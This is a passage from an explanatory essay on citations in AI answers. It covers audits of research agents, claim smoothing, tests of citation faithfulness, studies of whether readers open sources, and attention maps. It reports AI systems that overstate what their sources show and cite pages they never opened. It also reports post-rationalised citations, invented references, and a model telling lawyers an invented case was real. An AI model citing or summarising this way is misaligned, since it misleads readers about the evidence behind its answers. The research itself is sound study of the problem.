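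The kind of error differed between systems. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were unsupported statements, and most of the rest were missing or incomplete citations. Better source tracking would help with such citation errors. MS-Agent, for example, sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the original pages. In TrajectoryKit, which ran on a small model throughout, 95% of the errors were unsupported statements, often a precise statistic that the linked page didn't contain.

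Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. Replacing the researcher's notes with quotations from the pages raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation raised recall by about the same amount and precision to 91.0%. The standard errors for recall were three to four points, so the size of the recall gains is uncertain. A language model again judged the sentences, and its verdicts matched human reviewers' on 76% of 50 test sentences.

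### When the links check out but the conclusion doesn't

A report can cite real, relevant pages for every statement and still give a false impression of the evidence. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call it smoothing when a report draws a stronger or broader conclusion than its sources justify as a whole. They describe three common patterns:

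- A report combines separate findings into a claim that nobody has tested. One report promised that three ways of making models faster would work together, although its sources had only studied them individually.
- A result from particular conditions becomes a general rule.
- The wording settles a question that is still open. One report wrote that a training method "fundamentally resolves" a problem that, according to its sources, the method only reduces.

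To measure this, Singha Roy and colleagues had a program extract the main conclusions from each report. One agent then searched the cited pages for evidence supporting each conclusion, and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A language model compared the conclusion with both sets of evidence and scored it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more meant the conclusion was materially misleading.

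On a set of 65 research questions, 27% of conclusions by GPT Sol 5.6 scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The exact shares are uncertain because a judge model assigned the scores. Two people also scored 73 of the conclusions. In 93% of cases, the judge model's score was within one point of the first person's, but that person agreed with only 62% of its judgements that a conclusion was materially misleading. The two people often disagreed with each other too. Still, the differences between systems are probably too large for the judge model's errors to explain.

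Some smoothing may happen because the agents see little of their sources. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on short extracts in the search results, which may leave out a study's limitations. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave Sonnet 5 the full text of the pages, the share of materially misleading conclusions fell from 61% to 51%. Instructing the model to match each claim to the strength of the evidence reduced the share to 44% without the full text and 25% with it.

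## Did the model use the source it cites?

As the bridge example showed, a model can answer from its training and still cite a page that supports the claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. They say a citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if it meets three conditions:

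- The document was among those the system retrieved and gave to the model.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document causally affected the statement.

In their example, someone asks for the capital of Germany. The model answers "Berlin" and cites a document that contains the answer. If the model took the answer from the document, the citation is faithful. If it produced the answer from its training and then found a document to support it, the citation is correct but unfaithful. The output is identical in both cases, so neither readers nor auditors who check whether pages support claims can tell which happened. The model might also answer from its training and cite a document that only praises Berlin's nightlife, but a reader who opens that document can see the mistake.

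Even the first condition can be hard to check, since research agents often cite pages they haven't opened. Singha Roy and colleagues couldn't tell how much of those pages the Claude models had seen, because Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form.

### The planting test

Causal influence is harder still to observe. Wallat and colleagues reason that if a citation is faithful, an irrelevant change to some other document shouldn't affect it. They test this in four steps:

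1. Give the model a question and several passages, and get an answer with citations.
2. Copy a few words of the answer into a passage that the model didn't cite for them.
3. Ask the same question again, with the altered passage in the input.
4. See whether the model now cites the altered passage for the same statement.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked a model who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage from an article about him. Another passage summarised a Batman cartoon and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The researchers added four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of the cartoon passage and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, although the Ledger passage was still there.

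Wallat and colleagues ran the test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when they planted the words in a random passage, and in 55% when they used a passage that the answer already cited for something else. The rate was highest, at 57%, for passages that the model had marked as relevant but hadn't cited.

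That last figure now circulates without its context. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), for example, gives it as the upper limit for "current attributed RAG systems", but it comes from one 2024 model and one version of the test. It is the share of altered passages that the model cited, although Wallat and colleagues' own abstract describes it as a share of the citations that users see. It also leaves out runs in which the copied words didn't reappear in the new answer. If those runs count as cases without the citation, the rate is 39% (273 of 702).

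Command R+ also cites about three passages per statement, so it can cite an altered passage without dropping any of its original citations. For example, the researchers added "Carl Weathers" to a passage from Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model cited the irrelevant speech alongside the two passages it had cited before.

An altered passage might sometimes contain enough to support the claim, which would make the new citation reasonable. Wallat and colleagues checked this in the published version of their paper, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025). When the model had only the altered passage, it produced the statement again in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with roughly 30% to 40% for passages it had originally cited. They conclude that most altered passages didn't contain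 the claim. That's probably right, but the check is weak, because the model usually didn't reproduce the statement even from the original passages.

### Adding a control

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so an altered passage could gain a citation only at another passage's expense. They also added a control. A model might cite a passage even without the planted words, so they measured how often it did and subtracted:

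$$\text{effect} = P(\text{cited} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cited} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

In the researchers' main version of the test, the altered passage is one that the model retrieved but did not cite for the claim, which makes the second term zero. Removing the words restores the original input, and because the researchers ran the model without randomness, it gives its original answer again. The table shows the results for the original model and for three search agents that other researchers trained from it.

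| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The original model's rate varies fivefold between question sets, so no single figure describes it. On Natural Questions, which Wallat and colleagues also used, the rate is far below their 57%. The one-citation rule and the decision to count every run probably account for some of the difference, but the models also differ.

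The control matters most when the researchers plant words in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. They chose these passages because the original model had cited them, so its citation rate without the planted words was 100%. With the planted words, it cited the passages somewhere in its answer only 79% to 90% of the time. Without the control, those figures would look like evidence of widespread post-rationalisation.

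The model may still be citing sources it didn't use. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations on the sentence whose words they had copied, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points, though only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations on the copied statement, so the same mistake probably doesn't explain their 55%.

The three agents learned to search through reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded final answers matching a reference answer. This training left the rate about the same. The only statistically significant difference was an increase of 3 points for R-Search on RAGTruth. The experiment would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more, but it could have missed smaller ones.

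It isn't surprising that the training didn't help, since the rewards didn't depend on citing the right passage. But Khan and Bhuyan gave the agents fixed passages and didn't let them search. The agents might cite differently when they choose their own sources.

### What does a moved citation prove?

The planting test shows that copied words can move a citation, but it doesn't directly show that the original citation was unfaithful. In the Heath Ledger case, the model may have taken the name from the Ledger passage both times, then placed the citation by matching words. In that case the first citation would be faithful, since the passage did affect the answer. Or the model may have produced the name from memory both times, without using any passage.

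The test can't distinguish these cases because it changes what influences the *citation*, while the definition concerns what influenced the *statement*. A citation that doesn't change may also be unfaithful, if the model answers from memory and reliably cites the source that best matches its answer. The rates in the table could therefore be above or below the true share of unfaithful citations.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading of the moved citations, since their prompt told the model to use only the numbered passages and the altered passage did contain the words of the claim after planting. "Heath Ledger plays the" comes close to stating the answer when it appears at the end of a passage about the Joker, but "Carl Weathers" at the end of a Nixon speech doesn't. They haven't checked by hand how often each reading fits.

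Experiments on one model's activations suggest that citing depends on matching words. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" and supplied either a document that gave the answer or an unrelated one. They then copied activations between the two runs to find which ones made the model add a citation. The activations at "Uganda" in the question had a large effect, apparently because they carried information that the document mentioned the same name. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", had less effect than the researchers expected.

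Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may decide whether to cite in a process parallel to answering. But they didn't trace how the model reached its answers, so the two processes could overlap. A matching name is also a fairly sensible clue that a document is relevant, even if it's poor evidence that the model used the document.

### Changing the fact instead

A more direct test is to change a fact in the passages and see whether the answer changes. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a number, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the passages. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, a model answered "June 29, 1967", so it must have used them. When the passages gave 1866 for the Seljuk Empire, the model still answered 1037 and cited the passages. Abbas and colleagues count that as an answer from memory.

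Across six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims tested came from memory by this measure. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of those claims carried a citation. This was about the same share as for claims that followed the passages, so a citation did not show that the model had used its sources.

The models mostly did use the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of those. A model's ability to answer without a source is therefore weak evidence that it answered from memory.

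How often a model rejects the altered date depends on how wrong that date is. Qwen2.5-7B did so 4.6% of the time when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% of the time when it moved by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date may just be good judgement, and it doesn't show that the model would have ignored a passage it had no reason to doubt. The Berlin case is harder to settle because the document agrees with the model's memory, and the model may draw on both. Testing the model with a document that contradicts its memory can't fully show how it used the two when they agreed.

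The measured rate also depends on details of the method. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a model could still read the true date in a title. When they corrected this, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

They also argue that automatic checks for support can't detect when a model answers from memory, because the model cites a passage that agrees with what it wrote. This is right for ordinary passages like the one about Berlin, but their experiment is poor evidence for it. Their altered passages contradicted the model's answers, and the checking program missed this. A better program, or a reader who saw 1866 on the page, could have caught the contradiction.

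The 2026 tests don't show how often ChatGPT or Claude answers from memory, because all the models tested are far smaller than those behind the main chatbots. Within the Qwen family, the share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest. Larger models know more, so the trend might continue, but they may also be better at following their sources.

### Can the model say where its answer came from?

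Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model should be able to cite "model memory" when it didn't take a claim from a document. This would require some record of where the claim came from, and Sarkar doubted that models have one.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, tested four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model a one-sentence document and a question, then asked whether its answer came from the document or its own knowledge. Removing or replacing the document after the model had answered never changed its reply about the source. But when they copied in the stored internal state for the question and answer from a run with a different kind of document, every reply changed to match that run, even though the question and answer were identical.

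The replies therefore depend on a trace that the model leaves while answering, not on rereading the document. But the trace may record only that a relevant document was available, not that the model used it. The researchers also kept only the runs in which the model gave the expected reply, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate such replies are in general.

### When does this matter to a reader?

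If a reader only wants to verify a simple fact, such as the capital of Germany, a link to a source that supports the answer is equally useful whether or not the model used that source.

Faithfulness matters more when the material is too complex to check, and Wallat and colleagues give law and medicine as examples. A patient who can't follow a report of a clinical trial may accept an answer because it cites a respected journal. That makes sense only if the answer came from the report. If the model answered from memory and then found a paper that looked similar, the journal's standards didn't make the answer more reliable.

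Faithfulness also matters because the reason a model gives an answer affects how it answers later. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant cites the current dosing guideline for every answer, and for months staff find that the guideline supports what it says. They will probably expect its answers to change when the guideline does. But if the model has been answering from memory, it may keep giving the old dose and cite the new guideline for it.

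## Do people open the sources, and how do links affect their trust?

A link can expose an error only if the reader opens it, or at least looks at where it leads. The best record of how often this happens covers Google searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used data from 900 US adults who had agreed to let software record their browsing in March 2025. Of their 68,879 searches, 12,593 (18%) produced an AI summary. Participants clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to those results pages, and an ordinary search result on 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

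The 1% is a rough figure. Pew tracked only the first three links in each summary, so someone who opened the fourth counted as having left for another site. Pew ran the searches again in April to see what each page contained, and the summaries may have changed by then. On a phone, a summary may show no sources until the user taps "Show more", as the same team notes in a later research abstract. Someone who doubted the summary could also have opened an ordinary result instead, so a low rate doesn't prove that people skipped checking. Even if every click were a check, people would have checked on only about 9% of visits.

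Summaries appear more often for some kinds of search, such as questions, so they may not be the reason for the missing clicks. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) report in the abstract of *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that the difference remained after they allowed for the form of the query and each person's habits. A later experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, gives better evidence of cause. Participants installed a browser extension that removed Google's AI Overviews for a random subset of them. By the researchers' account in ProMarket, an online publication on economics and competition policy, over 1,000 people took part for two weeks. When an overview appeared, it cut clicks to other websites by 39.8% and increased searches that ended without any click by 34.5%.

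Most of the lost clicks probably came from people looking for an answer rather than checking one. But those people would have seen the page behind the claim, and now they don't. AI Overviews have also spread since Pew collected its data. They appeared on about 40% of US Google searches by mid-2026, according to *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026).

Liu cites a 2026 finding by Shi and colleagues that people followed a link to another site in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many answers. Many sessions also have no links to open, for example when someone wants help with an email.

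People look at sources more often in experiments. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let people ask their own questions and recorded when participants hovered over a citation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched over video as 16 people used ChatGPT, then recorded clicks in an online experiment with hard factual questions.

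| Setting | What counted as looking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Google pages with an AI summary | Clicking one of the first three links in the summary | 1% of visits |
| ChatGPT sessions | Following a link to another website | 5.4% of sessions |
| Online experiment, own questions | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers with citations (193 of 1,976) |
| Online experiment, hard questions | Clicking at least one source | 25.8% of answers with sources (318 of 1,232) |
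| Video sessions | Checking a source | 63.8% of answers with sources (30 of 47) |

The last two rates are poor guides to everyday use. Participants in both studies had to settle on an answer and weren't supposed to search the web, so the links were their only way to check. In the video sessions, a researcher was also watching, and participants had often asked ChatGPT for the sources themselves.

The average for the hard questions also hides a split between participants. Each participant saw four answers with sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source, 45 clicked one every time, and only 74 fell in between.

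### Asking the chatbot instead

Some people check an answer by questioning the chatbot about it. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied two public collections of real conversations, mostly with ChatGPT but also with Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. Users replied to a checkable claim or recommendation in 368,644 cases, and in 28.7% of these they asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer.

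About 31.9% of the answers appealed to an outside authority, such as "research" or "experts", while 1.33% contained a written web address. The first figure is probably too high, because the program that detected such appeals was right about only two-thirds of the cases in a small check. Correcting for that would lower the share to about 21%, still 16 times the share with an address.

The second figure has a more serious problem, because the records may have lost sources that users saw on screen. The saved conversations from ChatGPT and Gemini have no field for source panels. Perplexity is a search product that lists sources beside its answers, yet only 0.5% of its recorded answers contain a web address in the text. The 1.33% therefore can't be the share of answers that came with a link. The comparison does show that chatbot answers often use phrases such as "according to experts", which don't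 give readers a source they can open.

The 28.7% doesn't measure successful checking either. The records contain no clicks, and they leave out anyone who read an answer, opened a source and never replied. They count someone who checked elsewhere and then continued the conversation as having accepted the answer. Asking "Are you sure?" also sends the question back to the same model. When the New York lawyers did this, the model told them that an invented case was real.

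Scrutiny was concentrated in some conversations, just as clicking was concentrated among some people. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five of these exchanges, users questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers. Users were also more likely to question or dispute an answer that contained a web address. Perhaps the page gave them grounds for an objection, or perhaps chatbots supply more addresses to people who are already sceptical, but the records don't show which.

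### Do people trust an answer more when it has citations?

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 303 people each typed ten questions of their own and rated how much they trusted each answer, from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Depending on the group, answers had zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a small number that showed a web address when the participant moved the mouse over it. Some participants got relevant addresses, while others got random ones from earlier participants' questions.

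Even the relevant citations were unfaithful in Wallat and colleagues' sense, because a program found them by searching Google after the model had written its answer. Participants had no way to know this.

Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. Having any citation raised trust by a statistically significant but small amount, less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The test also treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The source icons that Warren and colleagues tested did not reliably change how accurate people thought an answer was.

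Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their estimates support this only weakly. A relevant citation raised trust by about 0.39 points. A random one raised it by 0.27 points less, a gain of about 0.13.

The 0.27-point gap in trust between answers with relevant citations and answers with random ones is hard to explain. Participants could tell the two apart only by uncovering the address, which they did for about one answer in ten. To produce the gap, trust would have had to fall by nearly three points on those answers. But checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. Most of the gap may therefore reflect chance differences between the groups. The safer conclusion is that people trusted an answer slightly more when it had a citation number after it, and that they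 usually didn't check where it led.

Trust was lower when participants checked the citations. The paper's abstract calls this a decrease in trust, but it is only a correlation, because participants chose which citations to check. Someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to look. The study's theory, in which checking is a sign of distrust, predicts this. A bad address could also cause distrust, and some people may be more suspicious of everything. To find out whether checking itself lowers trust, researchers would have to pick answers at random and make people open their citations before rating the answers.

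Checking had no apparent lasting effect. People who uncovered a random citation trusted the next few answers about as much as before. Confident errors did have a lasting effect in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game, but players there learned that the answers were wrong, which an irrelevant address doesn't show. There were also few checks to analyse, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

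### Do sources help people reject wrong answers?

Kim and colleagues measured how 308 people used answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Kim and two of these colleagues also worked on the earlier experiment on "I'm not sure", which Kim led. Each participant answered eight two-choice factual questions with Theta's help, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta was right on half of them. Its answers came with or without an explanation (a paragraph of supporting details) and with or without three links.

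The researchers took the links from Perplexity and confirmed that the pages were real and relevant. The pages also tended to be accurate. The last row of the table averages participants' accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta when it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
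| Gave the right answer overall | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources reduced overreliance by lowering agreement with wrong answers, and they also raised agreement with right ones.

The questions were unusually hard because the researchers kept only those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. This is why participants who saw only the answer agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Sources may help less on questions where people's first guess is usually right.

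The best design also depends on how accurate the system is. Adding an explanation to the sources raised people's accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate system, they would do better with sources and an explanation than with sources alone once the system was right more than about 57% of the time (8.7/15.2). Most current chatbots would easily exceed that on everyday questions, but the explanation would still make their remaining errors harder to catch.

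When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. People chose whether to click here too, so the gap could partly reflect how careful they were. Nearly two-thirds of those who clicked still submitted the wrong answer, even though the pages were relevant and mostly accurate. They may have opened a page without finding the passage they needed, or found it and still believed Theta. People spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they clicked and 1.1 minutes when they didn't.

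Some people caught errors without any link. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the one about South America, the answer was yes, but the population figures put Brazil's share at about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

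Ding and colleagues' result suggests that citations raise trust without helping people judge the answer, while Kim and colleagues' suggests that they help protect people from wrong answers. The results differ partly because the teams measured different things. Kim and colleagues recorded participants' ratings as well as whether they agreed with the answer. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised participants' rating of how well it had justified the answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, and their confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43. Yet they agreed with the wrong answer less often. The ratings alone would have suggested that sources make people too trusting.

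The links also differed. Kim and colleagues showed the full web addresses of pages that could answer the question, and participants had little other information to use. Ding and colleagues showed numbers in place of the addresses, and many of the links weren't useful. Their participants also had less reason to open the links, because they had no task that depended on the answer.

Ding and colleagues didn't score the answers in their experiment for accuracy, so the higher trust there wasn't necessarily a mistake either. If most of the answers were right, a little more trust may have been deserved.

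Neither experiment shows whether people rely more on a wrong answer when its links can't expose the mistake. Kim and colleagues' links mostly led to accurate pages, and 45 participants said they had gone against Theta when it conflicted with the sources. Ding and colleagues used irrelevant links but measured only trust. Citation audits suggest that links often don't support the claims beside them. Most readers won't open a link, so it can only make the answer look better to them. Kim and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for bad links.

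Their video sessions suggest that sources can also mislead people about how a model reached its answer. Nine of the 16 participants thought that ChatGPT's responses gave at least a partly faithful account of this, two of them because of the sources. One said a citation implies "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". That assumption is false for post-rationalised citations, and opening the link wouldn't correct it if the page happened to agree with the answer.

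### When do people take sources into account?

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers, one of them better by design, and asked which they trusted more. The workers then chose again after seeing the same pairs with notes. Some notes listed supporting passages, some linked each statement to a passage, and some indicated whether the answer had missed important aspects of the topic. Across 300 comparisons, workers chose the better answer 84 times without notes and 165 times with them.

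In their comments, workers said sources had swayed them on factual questions, but they dismissed sources on matters of opinion. One wrote, "Sources are not needed for subjective questions". That is often reasonable, though an opinion about a disputed policy needs more support than one about the best Marvel film. Workers also preferred some of the worse answers because those answers were clearer or gave more practical advice.

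These notes were much more explicit than an ordinary link. They described answers without sources as having "no traceable origin". Workers still failed to choose the better answer in 45% of comparisons. Six of the 21 workers supplied 60% of the comparisons, so the sample is narrower than it looks. Some workers may also have changed their choice because they were asked the same question again right after reading a note.

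People may be more likely to open sources when a chatbot expresses doubt. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park had six people answer quiz questions with a chatbot whose answers sometimes began "I'm not sure". Participants opened the source for 70% of the answers with this phrase and 30% of those without it. The earlier experiment on hedges found an effect in the same direction. Biswas and Lin found a much weaker association in real conversations, where the odds that a user would ask for evidence rather than accept the answer were only about 10% higher when the answer expressed uncertainty. They couldn't see clicks, though, so people may have looked at sources without mentioning it.

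Half of the citations in the quiz led to unrelated pages. When participants opened the source, they accepted 58% of answers if the page matched and 16% if it didn't. The study was intended as a pilot, and its figures don't fit together well. Combined with the overall acceptance rates, they imply that when participants didn't open the source, they accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated source but only 62% of those with a matching one, even though they shouldn't have been able to tell the two apart. The increase in checking is plausible, but six participants are too few to establish its size.

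Rejecting an answer because its link is bad can also be a mistake. Half of the chatbot's answers were correct whether or not the citation matched, so participants who rejected answers with mismatched citations would have rejected correct answers along with wrong ones.

### What makes checking hard?

In *"Although Powerful, it's not Infallible"*, the title of which quotes a participant, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for work they had already planned, while thinking aloud. These were people with training in evaluating sources and a professional reason to get things right. They still ran into several obstacles:

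- **Some links failed.** They led to outdated or wrong pages. One participant asked for sources three times and got invented references, along with the same two links again and again.
- **Sources looked relevant when they weren't.** Titles matched the question, and answers often opened by repeating its wording. Participants discovered the mismatch only after reading further, and some then went back to see whether their own prompt was to blame.
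- **Claims were hard to find on the page.** Chatbots had reworded them, so searching for the same words failed. One participant looked for "mind perception theory" in a paper, found nothing, and succeeded only after dropping "theory".
- **It wasn't clear which sources mattered.** One answer listed 33 sources, although the text cited no more than five.

Participants also had reasons to delay or skip checking. Several waited until they needed the information for a paper or thesis, which saves effort if they discard most of the information, but they may absorb a false claim in the meantime. Six noticed errors and ignored them, usually because the detail didn't matter for the task. A properly formatted reference reassured some people before they had opened it. One successful check could also reassure people, as with a participant who confirmed one quotation in a paper and left three others unchecked.

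What participants already knew strongly influenced whether they checked the source. Those who knew a subject noticed when an answer conflicted with their knowledge, which led them to open the source. Those new to a topic couldn't make that comparison and often accepted the answer, though some checked more carefully because they knew so little. With only 16 participants, the study can't show how common either response is, and thinking aloud reveals only the decisions that people notice themselves making. Still, it suggests why links may be least useful to readers who are new to a topic, even though they depend on them most.

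## What does an attention map show?

An attention map displays numbers that the model computed while it processed the text. It may therefore show what an answer was based on more directly than a source link does, depending on how the model uses those numbers.

### One attention head

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and update the vectors in a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions. A head computes three new vectors at every position. The query determines which other positions match this one, the key determines which queries this position matches, and the value is the information this position passes on.

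To update position $i$, the head multiplies its query $q_i$ by the key $k_j$ of each position $j$ up to and including $i$. (Models that write text can't draw on later positions.) It then turns the resulting scores into attention weights with a function called softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query. The exponentials make every weight positive, and dividing by their total makes the weights add up to 1. If the scores for three tokens are 1.95, 0.69 and 0, their exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, and the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

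Finally, the head adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

The layer passes the outputs of all its heads through another learned matrix and adds the result to the vector at position $i$. An attention map shows the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ but not the values $v_j$.

### Which of the thousands of maps?

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's smallest Llama 3.1 model has 1,024 heads in 32 layers and the largest has 16,128 heads in 126 layers. Each head has its own weight for every pair of positions. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the largest model computes about 800 billion weights, so a single map has to omit most of them or average them.

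Anyone making an attention map first has to choose a position. In "The bridge opened in 1932", the model predicts "1932" from the position of the token before it, so the relevant weights are those at "in". The choice of layer can also change the picture. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a German-to-English translation system that had just written "a" and was about to write "student". Heads in the early layers attended mostly to "ein" ("a"), and those in the later layers to "Schüler" ("student").

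Averaging across heads can hide what a single head does. Suppose one of 32 heads in a layer gives "Bridge" a weight of 0.9 and the others give it 0.01 each. The average is about 0.04, so an averaged map would leave "Bridge" almost unshaded, while a map of the highest weight from any head would make it one of the darkest words.

### A large weight on a short vector

Suppose a head assigns the weights calculated above to three words in the question "When did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open?", and their value vectors have different lengths:

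| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Size of what it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Bridge | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 |
| open | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

"When" would be by far the darkest word on the map, but it contributes the least to the head's output. "Bridge" contributes nearly six times as much.

Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, a language model from 2018. Many heads give a very large weight to the special marker that separates passages in BERT's input. But the marker's vectors are short, and they tend to be shorter when the weight is larger, so the two largely cancel out. Common words also tend to have less influence because their vectors are shorter. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but almost no correlation with its attention weight (0.06).

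For most ordinary words, the distortion is smaller than in my invented example. Vector lengths within a head typically varied by about 22% around their average, although in the most variable head the longest was thirteen times the shortest. Multiplying the weight by the length is therefore clearly better than using the weight alone, but it still measures only how much a token adds to one head's output. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel each other out, and later layers may not use the result.

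### Attention sinks

In many models, the darkest token on the map is the first one. Researchers call such a token an attention sink because it collects attention whatever its meaning. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, 99% of heads met this standard on ordinary text, and 91% did on random strings of tokens.

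Barbero and colleagues used a stricter cut-off of 80%. By that standard, 46% of heads in the smallest Llama 3.1 model had a sink, and 78% in the largest. At least 62% of the largest model's attention must therefore go to a single token (0.78 × 0.8). The paper's introduction gives this share as almost 80%, but that figure appears to be the share of heads.

Sinks form partly because the weights in a head have to add up to 1. When no token is relevant, the head still can't give every token a weight of zero, so the weight has to go somewhere it has little effect, and the first token is available from every later position. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to a marker at the start of the text. This marker has the shortest value vector of all, so a dark first token on this head's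 map means that the head is contributing almost nothing.

Gu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights don't have to add up to 1, and sinks didn't appear. But models that have sinks depend on them. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with the start marker always in first place, and removing the marker raised its prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. They argue that sinks keep heads from mixing information too much, which would make the vectors at different positions hard to tell apart. According to *BOS Summary* (2026), other researchers think a sink may also carry information about the whole text.

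A designer could delete the first token from the map and rescale the rest, but this can be misleading too. If the first token gets 0.90 and "Bridge" gets 0.06, rescaling raises "Bridge" to 0.60, as if it had received most of the head's attention. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) also found sinks more than a thousand tokens into the text in one model.

Some newer models have a gate that largely removes the sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added one that multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, so a head no longer needs a sink to contribute nothing. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Maps of such a model look more sensible, but they don't show the gate. A head might give "Bridge" a weight of 0.8 while its gate values are near 0, and the map would still shade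 the word darkly.

### What the words have become by the later layers

The labels on a map are also misleading beyond the first layer. After that layer, the vector at "open" contains information that earlier heads brought in from "Sydney" and "Bridge". If a head in layer 20 attends to the position of "open", it may be copying the name of the bridge.

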